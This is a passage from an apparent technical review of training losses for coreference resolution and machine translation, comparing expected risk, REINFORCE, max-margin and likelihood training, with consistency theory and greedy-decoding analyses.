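Training on the metric alone gained 0.24 points, while training on a weighted sum of the metric and the word-level loss gained 0.64. Dropping the word-level loss therefore reduces the gain by 0.40 points, about as much as using stored candidates instead of fresh ones. Both reductions are larger than the 0.29-point gap between the best and worst of the five sentence-level losses. For someone building a translation system, keeping the word-level loss and using fresh candidates matter more than the choice between a margin and an expectation.

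The gain from expected risk also depends on the starting model. It was 0.64 points for a model trained with label smoothing, but only 0.33 for one trained with plain likelihood. Edunov and colleagues believe that label smoothing helps because it makes the model's distribution less sharp, which gives sentence-level training a better starting point.

#### Against beam search optimisation

Edunov and colleagues also compared expected risk with beam search optimisation, which applies a margin loss during the search. Their main network was much stronger than Wiseman and Rush's, so they rebuilt the older one for this test. The rebuilt network scored 23.93 BLEU with likelihood training, close to the original's 24.03. Expected risk raised its score by 2.75 points to 26.68, whereas beam search optimisation had raised the original's by 2.33. Both tests used a beam of five.

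This comparison is reasonably fair but incomplete. Edunov and colleagues took the result for beam search optimisation from the earlier paper and did not report variation between runs. They also rescaled BLEU within each candidate set to stop short sentences from dominating training, which they had not done in their main experiments. The 0.42-point advantage in gain is therefore less reliable than the differences in the seven-loss comparison.

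The size of a gain also depends on the baseline, so a large improvement over a weak model is poor evidence that one loss is better than another. On the same translation task, training with expected risk added 2.75 points with the older network and 0.61 with the newer one. On a much larger English-to-French dataset of 35.5 million sentence pairs, it raised BLEU from 40.58 to 40.95. After Edunov and colleagues improved that network with self-attention, which lets each word draw on information from the words before it, the gain shrank to 0.20.

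### What separates the two results

The experiments conflict less than their rankings suggest, because they tested different versions of each approach. Clark and Manning's REINFORCE samples links from the model, while Edunov and colleagues' expected risk compares candidates from beam search, which also produces the output at test time. If sampling lowered REINFORCE's scores on coreference, expected risk largely avoids the problem. Beam candidates gave better results than sampled ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since beam candidates are also better translations on average.

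The margin losses also differ in how many options they cover. Reward rescaling covers every option for a mention, whereas a margin loss for a sentence covers only 16 of an enormous number of possible translations. The max-margin loss can therefore be zero even if the model would prefer a bad translation outside those 16. Even then, expected risk continues to move probability towards the better candidates.

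Independent decisions also make the costs more precise. Reward rescaling measures the damage done by each link, whereas a translation's BLEU cost covers the whole sentence and doesn't show which words are wrong. This probably helps explain why measured costs were useful on coreference but added so little to sequence likelihood on translation. But it doesn't explain why the ranking of the two approaches reverses, because Clark and Manning's version of REINFORCE also evaluates each link separately.

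The number of acceptable answers may matter more. In coreference, the model only needs to score one correct antecedent highest. In translation, several candidates may be almost equally good, and a margin loss treats all but one of them as wrong.

Suppose three candidates have costs of 0.60, 0.61 and 0.90 and scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The second is nearly as good as the first and has the highest score. The max-margin loss raises the first candidate's score, lowers the second's by the same amount and ignores the third, which is much worse. If the candidates' probabilities are the softmax of these scores, expected risk raises the first two scores by about 0.031 times the learning rate and lowers the third by 0.062 times the learning rate. Edunov and colleagues consider it an advantage of expected risk that it can raise several good candidates instead of one that may be only marginally better.

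The advantage of expected risk seems modest. Sequence likelihood also raises the score of only one candidate and lowers that of a near-equal one, yet it came within 0.16 points of expected risk. This problem does not arise in the same form on coreference, because two antecedents from the right cluster usually both have a cost of zero, so the margin loss does not lower the second one's score.

Neither experiment can show which difference matters most, because Clark and Manning did not test expected risk over the model's highest-scoring clusterings, and Edunov and colleagues did not test single-sample REINFORCE. The evidence supports choosing a loss to suit the task, but not a general ranking of policy gradients and margin losses.

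### Coreference training in 2025 and 2026

Better networks soon improved coreference far more than any change of loss had. Reward rescaling had added 0.37 to the average of the three metrics. On the English test set that Clark and Manning used, that average rose from 67.2 for a leading system of 2017 to 83.1 for one of 2020, according to figures in Wang and Jin (2022), *Neural Coreference Resolution Based on Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the progress came from pretrained encoders such as BERT, which learn to represent words in context from large amounts of unlabelled text.

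The newer systems generally went back to maximizing likelihood. *Moving on from OntoNotes* (2021), for example, describes a model that goes through a document and assigns each mention to a cluster. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct cluster, with no term for B³ or any other metric.

Wang and Jin used reinforcement learning and reported an average F1 of 87.5 on the same English test set. But this result is little evidence about training on the metric, because their reward contains neither B³ nor the CoNLL score. The reward for linking two mentions is a score that the network itself computes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the distance between the mentions. The reported figures are also inconsistent. For CEAFe, a precision of 84.2 and a recall of 82.1 give an F1 of 83.1, not the reported 84.1. Recomputing F1 for all three metrics from their precision and recall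 lowers the average to 86.9.

The main current comparison is an annual shared task on multilingual coreference. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) describes ten systems tested on 27 datasets and does not mention a metric reward for any of them. The best system had an average CoNLL score of 77.11 across the datasets. This score is not comparable with the English scores above because the texts, languages and mention-matching rules differ.

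The winning system, which Straka (2026) describes in *CorPipe at CRAC 2026*, still resembles a mention-ranking model. A pretrained encoder processes the text, and the system then selects the most probable antecedent for each mention. Linking a mention to itself starts a new cluster, as choosing the dummy option does in a mention-ranking model.

The metric still influences such systems, but through model selection instead of the loss. For the 2025 task, Straka (2025), in *CorPipe at CRAC 2025*, trained 13 models, saved each after every one of 15 passes through the data, and chose among the 195 saved versions by their scores on development data. This selection needs no gradient. In 2026 he trained ten models of each size. Replacing the smallest encoder with the largest raised the test score from 69.19 to 75.95, and combining seven of the largest models raised it to 76.88.

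Large language models are catching up with these specialised systems. They usually repeat the text with a cluster label after each mention. The best such system scored 74.32 in 2026, less than three points behind the winner, while the gap a year earlier was about 13 points. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) attributed that earlier gap to researchers' limited understanding of how language models handle coreference.

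Supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training on correctly labelled examples, produced the best of these systems. Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), in *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on all the datasets together and then separately on each one. In development tests on a smaller model, their largest single gain came from labelling only the main word of each mention, which raised the score from 51.44 to 54.40. The official metric checks only that word, so the metric shaped the output format. When the scorer required complete mentions to match, the final system's score fell from 74.32 to 41.83.

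Other recent work also improves the training examples or procedure instead of rewarding the metric. DAggerCoref, another 2026 entry, trains its antecedent scorer on an equal mix of correct mentions and mentions the system predicted. Like Data as Demonstrator, this prepares the model for its own mistakes without using the metric in the loss. In *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025), Gan, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to label one mention at a time, which stopped the models from altering the source text as they copied it.

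Metric rewards have not returned to coreference, plausibly because the original gain was small and reward rescaling requires many evaluations of B³ for each document. Edunov and colleagues' results also suggest that the gain might shrink on a stronger network. But no recent comparison seems to have tested reward rescaling on a modern pretrained encoder, so its value there is unknown.

Metric-based rewards are used in event extraction, a neighbouring task in which a system finds the events in a text and their participants. The earlier system EventRL used an overall F1 score as its reward. *EAGER* (2026) replaces this score with separate rewards for valid output, correct extraction, support in the source text, a balanced number of predictions and precise boundaries. A language model that labels coreference could learn from a clustering score in the same way, because the training only needs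 a score for each sampled answer.

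## Whether training on samples harms a model that decodes greedily

Clark and Manning attribute REINFORCE's small gain to the mismatch between sampling links in training and taking the top-scoring link at test time. They also object that REINFORCE trains the model to give every correct antecedent a high probability.

The mismatch between sampling and greedy decoding exists partway through training. But the best possible solution for expected reward is also the best for greedy decoding, so any lasting harm must come from models that cannot reach that solution or from training that stops before reaching it.

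### One decision under both losses

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.32 and 0.28 to a mention's two correct antecedents and 0.40 to one wrong candidate. Sampling picks a correct antecedent 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always picks the wrong candidate.

With a reward of 1 for a correct link and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward J is 0.60. Its derivative with respect to the score of option k is

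$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s(k)} = p(k)\,\big(R(k) - J\big)$$

The table compares the resulting changes in the scores with those from a max-margin loss in which every error costs 1.

| Option | Probability | Policy gradient | Max-margin update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.32 | +0.128 | +1 |
| B (correct) | 0.28 | +0.112 | 0 |
| C (wrong) | 0.40 | −0.240 | −1 |

The policy gradient also raises B, which doesn't help greedy decoding, but it still closes the gap between A and C. If the three scores can move freely and training takes small steps, A overtakes C when each has a probability of about 0.35. Greedy decoding, which was always wrong before, is now always right, although the expected reward has risen only from 0.60 to 0.65.

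The two losses differ more as training continues. The max-margin loss reaches zero once A's score leads C's by 1, when the probabilities are 0.54 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.20 for C. The policy gradient for C is still −0.160 at that point, and it shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The extra training doesn't change the output for this mention, but in a network that uses the same parameters for every mention, it could use up capacity needed for other decisions.

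The policy gradient also has a weakness unrelated to decoding. If the model is confidently wrong and puts probability 0.98 on C and 0.01 on each correct option, the gradient for C is only −0.020, a twelfth of its value in the table, while the max-margin update is still −1. REINFORCE therefore learns slowly from the mistakes that most need correcting, which could explain a small gain just as well as the mismatch with greedy decoding could.

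### The best solution for expected reward

Expected reward can be high even when some correct antecedents are improbable. In the example it equals p(A) + p(B), so giving A 60% and B 0% scores the same as giving each 30%. Training also widens the gap between A and B, because A starts slightly ahead and gets the larger increase at every step. By the time C has fallen to 3%, A has 57% and B has 40%.

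The usual likelihood loss for coreference has the same property, since it takes the logarithm of the same sum. Its gradient is the policy gradient divided by J, which here gives +0.213, +0.187 and −0.400. Later coreference systems generally went back to this loss, which suggests that raising several correct antecedents is not a serious handicap for greedy decoding.

The general argument rests on the fact that expected reward is linear in the probabilities of complete outputs:

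$$J = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y) \le \max_y R(y)$$

The average reward equals the highest possible reward only if every output with a positive probability has that reward, because any probability on a worse output lowers the average. At the optimum, greedy decoding picks an output with positive probability, so it picks one of the best. A softmax never gives an option a probability of exactly zero, so a real model can only approach this optimum by making its scores more and more extreme.

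The argument also covers ambiguous inputs, for which R(y) is the average reward over the possible correct answers. This makes expected reward consistent: with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, maximising it also gives greedy decoding the best achievable metric score. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees*, prove this for a loss that they call the structured mean absolute error:

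$$L = \sum_{y'} \big(1 - \text{cost}(y', y)\big)\,\big(1 - p(y')\big)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a term that doesn't depend on the model, minus the expected value of 1 − cost. Minimising this loss is therefore the same as maximising expected reward.

#### The other links in the document

Most rewards in coreference depend on several links at once, which adds a second mismatch. In training, Clark and Manning's version of REINFORCE evaluates each link with the other links sampled from the model, but at test time the other links are the model's highest-scoring choices.

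In the earlier six-mention example, the gold clusters are {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. Suppose the model has joined e and f to d, and gives d probabilities of 0.40 for "no antecedent", 0.38 for c, and 0.11 each for a and b. Greedy decoding gets d right, so linking c to b would raise B³ F1 by 0.125. When d wrongly links to c, however, the same link lowers F1 by 0.097, and when d links to a or b it lowers F1 by 0.011. Averaged over samples of d, the correct link for c is worth only

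$$0.40 \times 0.125 - 0.38 \times 0.097 - 0.22 \times 0.011 = 0.011$$

The average still favours the correct link, but at less than a tenth of its value under greedy decoding. Reward rescaling would use the full 0.125, because it holds the other links at the model's top choices. The difference shrinks as the model becomes more certain about d. For example, with 0.90 on "no antecedent", 0.08 on c and 0.01 each on a and b, the sampled value rises to 0.105.

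### When a model cannot get everything right

A real model has a limited number of parameters, and improving one decision can make another worse. Suppose it has to choose between two settings, which give the correct answers to two yes-or-no cases the following probabilities:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Case 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| **Expected reward** | 0.675 | 0.60 |
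| **Greedy accuracy** | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Average likelihood loss** | 0.452 | 0.511 |
| **Average max-margin loss** | 0.600 | 0.595 |

Training on expected reward would choose the first setting, and greedy decoding would then get one case wrong instead of none. It would choose this setting because raising case 1 from 0.60 to 0.90 adds more to the average than case 2 loses, although it doesn't change the greedy output. Likelihood training makes the same choice. The max-margin loss favours the second setting only slightly, because it also penalises correct answers that lead by less than the margin.

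This harm arises only if the model cannot make its scores larger. If it could multiply every score in the second setting by ten, the probability of each correct answer would rise from 0.60 to 0.98, and the second setting would also have the higher expected reward. In general, if some setting of the parameters makes greedy decoding right on every training example, and the model can scale up its scores, then expected reward can get as close to its maximum as training allows, and greedy decoding is also right at the end of training. Penalties on large parameters and early stopping both limit this scaling.

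When no setting of the weights gets every example right, scaling them up doesn't always help. For example, a model might have a single weight w and face 20 yes-or-no cases. The correct answer's score leads by w in 11 of them and by −10w in the other 9. With greedy decoding, any positive w gets 11 cases right and any negative w gets 9. Yet the expected reward under sampling is highest, at 0.66, when w is about −0.35. There the model is almost certain to get each of the 9 cases right, and it still gets the other 11 right 41% of the time. Large positive weights give an expected reward of at most 0.55.

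The max-margin loss also fails here. Its minimum is at w = −0.1, because a positive w produces very large violations in the 9 cases. Clark and Manning write that the disadvantage of REINFORCE does not occur in max-margin approaches. Their claim is right about sampling, but minimizing a margin loss can also reduce greedy accuracy when a model cannot fit all its data.

### How far greedy decoding can fall behind

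The rate of errors under sampling puts a limit on the rate of greedy errors. Take one decision with m correct options, and let ε be the total probability of the wrong ones. If greedy decoding is wrong, some wrong option has a probability q at least as high as that of each correct option. The correct options together then have at most mq, and q is at most ε, so

$$1 - \varepsilon \le m q \le m\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{m+1}$$

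Greedy decoding can therefore be wrong only where sampling is wrong at least 1/(m + 1) of the time. Averaged over many decisions with at most m correct options each, the greedy error rate is at most (m + 1) times the sampling error rate. In the example with A, B and C, m is 2 and the sampling error rate is 0.40, which is above 1/3, so greedy decoding can be wrong.

With one correct option, the factor is two. This matches a result in learning theory about Gibbs classifiers, which draw a classifier at random for each prediction. Replacing the random draw with a majority vote at most doubles the error rate.

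The bound becomes loose for large clusters. For a pronoun with 50 correct antecedents, the factor is 51, so the sampling error must fall below 2% before the bound rules out a greedy mistake. The worst case occurs only if the model spreads its probability almost equally over all 50 antecedents and one wrong option, which seems unlikely after training.

A different bound uses the model's confidence instead of the number of correct options. Define the shortfall of an output as the best possible reward minus its own. The expected shortfall includes the top output's shortfall multiplied by that output's probability, so

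$$\text{shortfall of the top output} \le \frac{\text{expected shortfall}}{\text{probability of the top output}}$$

If the top option has a probability of 0.8, greedy decoding can lose at most 1.25 times as much reward as sampling does. With n possible outputs, the top one has a probability of at least 1/n, which leads to the factor of n in the guarantee that Mao and colleagues prove for expected reward. This limit can be quite tight for a single link, but it is useless in practice for a whole document, because n is extremely large and even the most probable set of links may have a tiny probability.

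The probability of a correct link can be split among many antecedents, while "no antecedent" is always a single option, so the mismatch should show up mainly as false new errors, in which the model wrongly gives a mention no antecedent, and as lower recall. REINFORCE did lower B³ recall relative to fixed costs in both languages, but reward rescaling, which does not train on samples, lowered it almost as much in Chinese, so this is weak evidence. A more direct test, which Clark and Manning do not report, would count the mentions whose correct antecedents together have most of the probability but for which greedy decoding still chooses wrongly.

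### What consistency theory implies for max-margin losses

Max-margin training looks worse in theory than it did on coreference. Nowak-Vila and colleagues studied when minimising the max-margin loss with margin rescaling also minimises the real cost. It always does for the two-label support vector machine, but the conditions are much stricter when there are more possible outputs.

A simple failure needs three possible answers and a cost of 1 for any mistake. Suppose that, for a given input, the correct answer is the first in 40% of cases, the second in 32% and the third in 28%. The best prediction is the first. If all three scores are equal, the loss is 1. Raising the first score by a small amount t changes the average loss to

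$$0.40\,(1 - t) + 0.60\,(1 + t) = 1 + 0.20\,t$$

so training pushes it back down. The loss has its minimum where all three scores are equal, and greedy decoding then has no basis for choosing the first answer. Expected reward has no such problem. It is highest when the model puts all its probability on the first answer.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the max-margin loss can be consistent only if the cost meets two conditions. First, it must be a distance, which means that the cost between two outputs never exceeds the total cost of going through a third. Second, for any three outputs, there must be a single output, possibly one of the three, that lies between each pair, so that the cost between the two equals the sum of their costs to that output. They also prove that the loss is consistent for distances along the branches of a tree, which meet both conditions. An example is predicting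 a star rating with the difference in stars as the cost.

B³ fails the second condition with only three mentions. If the cost is 1 minus F1, the clusterings {a, b}, {c}; {a}, {b, c}; and {a, c}, {b} differ from one another by 1/3. An output halfway between every pair would need a cost of 1/6 to each of the three. Neither of the two remaining clusterings meets this requirement, since three separate mentions have a cost of 0.20 and one cluster of three has a cost of 0.29. A max-margin loss over complete clusterings, with B³ as the cost, is therefore not consistent in general.

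A milder condition, which may hold more often, is that the cost is a distance and one output has a probability of at least one half. The max-margin loss then leads to the right prediction. In the example above, raising the first answer from 40% to 60% changes the slope from +0.20 to −0.20, so the first score rises until it leads by the margin. However, *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) notes that consistency is much harder to achieve when the number of outputs grows exponentially. It proposes a loss that adds a minimisation inside the maximum and is consistent for any cost.

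#### Why the theory and the coreference results disagree

Taken at face value, these theorems favour expected reward, but it did worse than reward rescaling on coreference. The theorem of Nowak-Vila and colleagues does not directly cover reward rescaling, because it concerns margin rescaling and Clark and Manning used slack rescaling. It also assumes that only the correct output has zero cost, whereas a mention can have several correct antecedents.

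Mao and colleagues partly address this gap by showing that slack rescaling and several related losses are also not consistent in general when there are more than two outputs. Their proof still compares each wrong output with a single annotated one.

The problem is easier when a mention has several correct antecedents. Suppose a pronoun refers either to an entity with antecedents A and B or to another entity with the single antecedent C. The loss uses only the higher of A's and B's scores, so the choice is between two options, as in the two-label case, which always works. Under slack rescaling, this holds even if the two mistakes have different penalties, because the slope of the loss then depends on which choice has the lower expected penalty. The failure above can still occur when at least three entities are plausible (or two and "no antecedent") and none reaches a probability of one half.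 Such mentions may be too rare in annotated text to affect the overall score much.

Consistency also assumes that the model can represent any function. With a restricted model, an inconsistent loss can outperform a consistent one. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, studied data that a linear model could classify perfectly. They proved that the standard multiclass max-margin loss, which is not consistent in general, finds a perfect linear model on such data. A loss that is consistent in general left an error rate above a fixed positive level. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020) found that a more carefully chosen set of scoring functions can remedy such failures, so the result depends on the combination of loss and model.

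As argued earlier, expected reward also passes this second test when a model can scale up its scores. Neither theory therefore explains why REINFORCE should do worse than a margin loss. Both describe the best solution to each training problem but don't guarantee that gradient descent finds it. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) raises this problem for other consistent losses that are not convex, and the same problem applies to expected reward. Training could stop well short of the optimum if, for example, the model learns slowly from confident mistakes.

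Newer losses try to combine consistency with easier optimisation. The structured logistic loss of Mao and colleagues replaces 1 − p(y′) in the formula above with −log p(y′). If this loss is within ε of its minimum, the error under the metric is within 2√ε of its own minimum, whatever the number of outputs. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) uses a smooth loss that is linear near zero to get a bound proportional to ε instead of √ε. Unlike consistency alone, these bounds limit how much a small training error can matter at test time.

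### Switching off the noise after training

In a closely related practice in robotics, developers add random noise to a controller during training so that it can explore, then remove the noise before using the controller, because random behaviour may be unsafe or hard to trace. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, analysed how much this practice can reduce performance. They start with a deterministic controller and add noise either to each action or to the controller's parameters once per attempt.

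Their main condition is that small changes in the actions or parameters cause only small changes in the expected reward. Let L be the greatest rate of change, d the number of dimensions to which the noise is added, and σ the size of the noise in each. For any parameters, the reward with noise and the reward without it then differ by at most

$$B = L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

Once its noise is removed, the controller that training finds by maximising the noisy reward earns at most 2B less than the best noise-free controller. Adding noise to the best noise-free controller lowers its reward by at most B. The trained controller does at least as well under noise, and removing its noise lowers its reward by at most another B. Montenegro and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is at least 0.28B, which shows that the loss can depend on the noise level.

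Reducing the noise slows learning. With a fixed noise level, and also assuming that no local optimum is much worse than the best solution, the number of samples needed to reach a training error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³. This error doesn't include the loss from switching off the noise. To reduce that loss as well, the noise has to shrink in proportion to ε, and the number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁵ for smooth problems and 1/ε⁷ for others. Halving the error then takes about 32 times as many samples for smooth problems and 128 times as many for others, compared with 8 times as many when the noise is fixed.

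They tested this on three simulated robots with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The difference between noisy and noise-free performance grew with the noise, as the theory predicts. But the best noise-free controllers came from variances of 1 or 10, not from the lowest variance.

Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to tasks with constraints, such as driving to a destination without collisions. Under similar assumptions, they prove that training with noise and then switching it off converges to the best deterministic controller that satisfies the constraints.

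Sampling a link is the same as adding Gumbel noise to the scores and decoding greedily, so greedy decoding after training removes the noise in the same way. But the guarantee does not carry over, because B³ jumps when the top choice changes, and no finite L holds across a jump. Montenegro and colleagues fix the noise level in advance, whereas a coreference model can reduce the noise relative to its scores by making the scores larger. If training does this, it partly corrects the mismatch.

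McAllester and Keshet prove a result closer to coreference in *Generalization Bounds and Consistency for Latent Structural Probit and Ramp Loss*. They study linear models that choose a discrete output after random noise changes their parameters, and they train on the expected cost. With enough data, the noisy model's cost approaches the lowest cost any linear model can achieve. No convex loss can guarantee this.

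Removing the noise is riskier when the output depends on hidden structure that isn't annotated, such as the word alignment between a sentence and its translation. McAllester and Keshet state that in such cases, some sequences of models approach the lowest loss with noise but stay a fixed distance above it without noise. Coreference links are also hidden, since annotators mark only clusters. The result shows that the harm can persist in principle, but not that ordinary training leads to such models.

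### Greedy decoding of word sequences

In translation, search errors add a further gap, because training can put the right output first and greedy decoding can still miss it. Suppose a model can produce only three sentences:

| First word | Sentence | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1 | 0.27 | No |
| "the" | 2 | 0.25 | Yes |
| "a" | 3 | 0.48 | Yes |

Sampling is right 73% of the time, and the most probable sentence is correct. But greedy decoding starts with "the", which has a total probability of 0.52, and then continues with sentence 1, which is wrong. This could not happen in a single choice among the three sentences, because with two correct options a greedy mistake requires a sampling error of at least one third, and the sampling error here is only 0.27. The factor of m + 1 therefore does not hold when greedy decoding works word by word.

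Greedy decoding always finds a sentence whose probability is above one half, because each of its words must then have a probability above one half given the words before it. Long sentences seldom reach that level. If a model gives each word of a 20-word sentence a probability of 0.95, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.36. At the optimum of expected reward, greedy decoding still produces a sentence with the highest reward, because every sentence with a positive probability has that reward and greedy decoding never chooses a word with a probability of zero. Away from that optimum, a translation model can lose quality because greedy decoding misses the most probable sentence, and also because the most probable sentence can have a lower reward than the average sample.

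## Training for the decoder that will be used

If training on samples works poorly for a model that will decode greedily, the obvious remedy is to run the test-time decoder during training. Wiseman and Rush did this for beam search by computing the loss within the search. Greedy decoding is difficult to train on because its single output changes only in jumps, so the metric provides no gradient. Methods must get a gradient another way, and most match only part of the test-time procedure.

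### The greedy output as a baseline

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, kept REINFORCE and changed the baseline. For each image, the model samples one caption and also writes one greedily. The update is

$$\big(R(y_{\text{sample}}) - R(y_{\text{greedy}})\big)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_{\text{sample}})$$

Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one, and less probable if it scores lower. When the two captions are the same, nothing changes. The method needs one extra round of decoding, but no second network to predict the reward.

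The reward was CIDEr, a captioning metric that counts word sequences shared with human captions and gives more weight to sequences that are rare in the captions of other images. On a standard set of photographs, training with this reward raised one model's CIDEr from 101.3 to 111.4 and its BLEU, which was not in the reward, from 31.3 to 33.3. An ensemble of such models raised the best CIDEr on the benchmark's public server from 104.9 to 114.7.

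These gains are evidence for training on the metric, but not for matching training to the decoder. The greedy caption does not depend on the sampled one, so using its reward as a baseline changes only the noise in the gradient estimate. Training still maximises the expected reward of sampled captions.

In the four-mention example with d linked to c, the greedy output starts a new cluster for c and scores 0.706. With that score as the baseline, a sample that does the same gives no update, and a sample that links c correctly gives −0.030 for the score of "no antecedent". The average is −0.016, the true value. With the expected reward as the baseline, the two estimates were −0.018 and −0.014, so the greedy baseline is far better than none but noisier than the average reward. Similarly, in captioning, *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy caption's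 reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same image, and scores went up.

### Training on greedy choices

A model can train directly on its greedy output if the loss is smooth when that output is held fixed. *Seq2Slate* (Bello, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) does this for ranking, where the items a user will click should come first in the list. The network places one item at a time, and each choice depends on the items already placed. At every step, a cross-entropy loss rewards high probability on the clicked items not yet placed.

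They compared two ways of producing the order used to compute this loss. When the model samples the order, the gradient has two parts: one lowers the loss along the sampled order, and a REINFORCE term makes orders with a high loss less probable. When the model chooses the order greedily, the first part is enough. Using only that part ignores the chance that an infinitesimal change in the scores switches the model to a different order, but this happens only where two items tie.

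The tests used two public datasets with simulated clicks, and every model decoded greedily. NDCG@10 scores the first ten positions and gives more weight to clicked items nearer the top.

| Training | Yahoo, NDCG@10 | Web30k, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, sampled order | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Cross-entropy, greedy order | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| REINFORCE with NDCG@10 as reward | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| None (the original ranking) | 0.69 | 0.54 |

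Matching the decoder made no measurable difference, but changing the loss did, at least on the harder dataset, where REINFORCE slightly worsened the ranking. REINFORCE also took four times as long to converge. These results suggest that the weak learning signal from a single reward per output was a bigger problem than the mismatch with greedy decoding.

In translation, greedy decoding can also miss good sentences that beam search finds. To correct for this, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Stable and Effective Learning Strategy for Trainable Greedy Decoding*, trained a small network that adjusts the internal state of an already trained translation model at each word. Gu, Cho and Li had earlier trained such a network with policy gradients, but the training was very unstable. Chen and colleagues instead ran beam search with a beam of 35 on the training sentences, kept the candidate with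 the highest BLEU for each, and trained the network to maximize that candidate's likelihood.

Greedy decoding with the extra network beat plain greedy decoding in 17 of 18 combinations of language pair and architecture. The average gain was 0.95 BLEU points, about four fifths of the gain from a beam of four. On one German-to-English test, greedy decoding with the network scored 28.74, against 27.44 for plain greedy decoding and 28.80 for the beam, and ran nearly twice as fast as the beam. Training for the greedy decoder clearly helped here, even though the model never decoded greedily in training. Training used the metric only to choose the targets, much as the sequence likelihood loss of Edunov and colleagues does.

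### Searching over parameters

The match can be closer if the randomness moves from the outputs to the parameters. A slightly altered network still decodes greedily, and its outputs have a definite score. Welleck and Cho (2020), in *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling*, built a training method on this idea. Random directions seldom help in a network with over a hundred million parameters, so they let the likelihood gradient guide the search. One update goes as follows:

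1. The current model decodes a batch of inputs, and its average task loss on them is C(θ).
2. Training draws four candidate changes to the parameters. Each is equally likely to be pure noise or the likelihood gradient plus noise.
3. For each candidate Δ, the altered model decodes the same batch, which gives C(θ + Δ).
4. The update is a weighted average of the candidates, with weights

$$w(\Delta) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[C(\theta) - C(\theta + \Delta)]\big)}{q(\Delta)}$$

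Here q(Δ) is the density from which the candidates are drawn, and α controls how strongly the best candidate dominates. The decoder can use greedy search, beam search or any other method, because training doesn't differentiate through it. Each candidate is scored on the whole batch, whereas a policy gradient weights each sampled sentence by that sentence's score alone.

In their first experiment, Welleck and Cho trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue Wikipedia passages. The training minimized the edit distance between the model's continuation and the real one, divided by the length of the real one. All the results below use greedy decoding, and the two other methods had some likelihood training mixed in.

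| Training | Edit distance | Never finished | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.945 | 34.4% | 53.0% |
| Parameter search | 0.925 | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| Minimum risk | 0.929 | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Policy gradient | 0.904 | 5.1% | 24.6% |

The policy gradient got the lowest edit distance under greedy decoding, although it trained on samples. It also did best on a second task loss, the improbability of the output under a fixed language model, scoring 48.4 against 64.9 for parameter search, but it did so by writing continuations of only about four tokens. Parameter search did better on properties the losses did not measure. The model it trained on edit distance repeated itself less, and with both losses the model's fit to real text stayed closer to the original model's.

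On German-to-English translation, parameter search with greedy decoding in training raised BLEU by 0.32 points, from 34.71 to 35.03, measured with a beam of five. Minimum risk training had raised it by 0.24 and 0.50 points on the same task in two earlier studies. The translation results therefore also give no sign that using the greedy decoder in training beats sampling.

#### Evolution strategies for language models

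Evolution strategies drop the likelihood gradient and rely on noise alone. If F(θ) is the reward of the greedy outputs, ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution and σ is its size, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

This is the identity behind REINFORCE, applied to randomly drawn parameters instead of randomly drawn words. F is discontinuous, but its average over the noise is smooth. As with the controllers of Montenegro and colleagues, some mismatch remains because training improves the average performance of many noisy models, while the test uses the model without noise. This mismatch shrinks as σ gets smaller.

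In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this to language models with billions of parameters, using only about 30 altered copies per update. They decoded greedily so that differences in reward came from the parameters, not from random sampling. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, the method outscored PPO and GRPO on several Qwen and Llama models. It differs from them in nearly every respect, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the decoder.

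It is surprising that 30 random directions are enough. One possible reason is that the neighbourhood of a large pretrained model is full of versions that are better at particular tasks, as shown in work by Gan and Isola that *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) cites.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues combined altered parameters with GRPO. In their best variant, four altered copies of the model each wrote four of the 16 answers to a problem, and training compared all 16. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.99% with ordinary GRPO to 44.04% for an Olmo 3 model, and from 45.37% to 46.88% for a Qwen model. But the copies sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, and the tests also used sampling. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave each of the 16 answers its own copy and decoded greedily, the reward fluctuated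 wildly, and even the most stable run did markedly worse.

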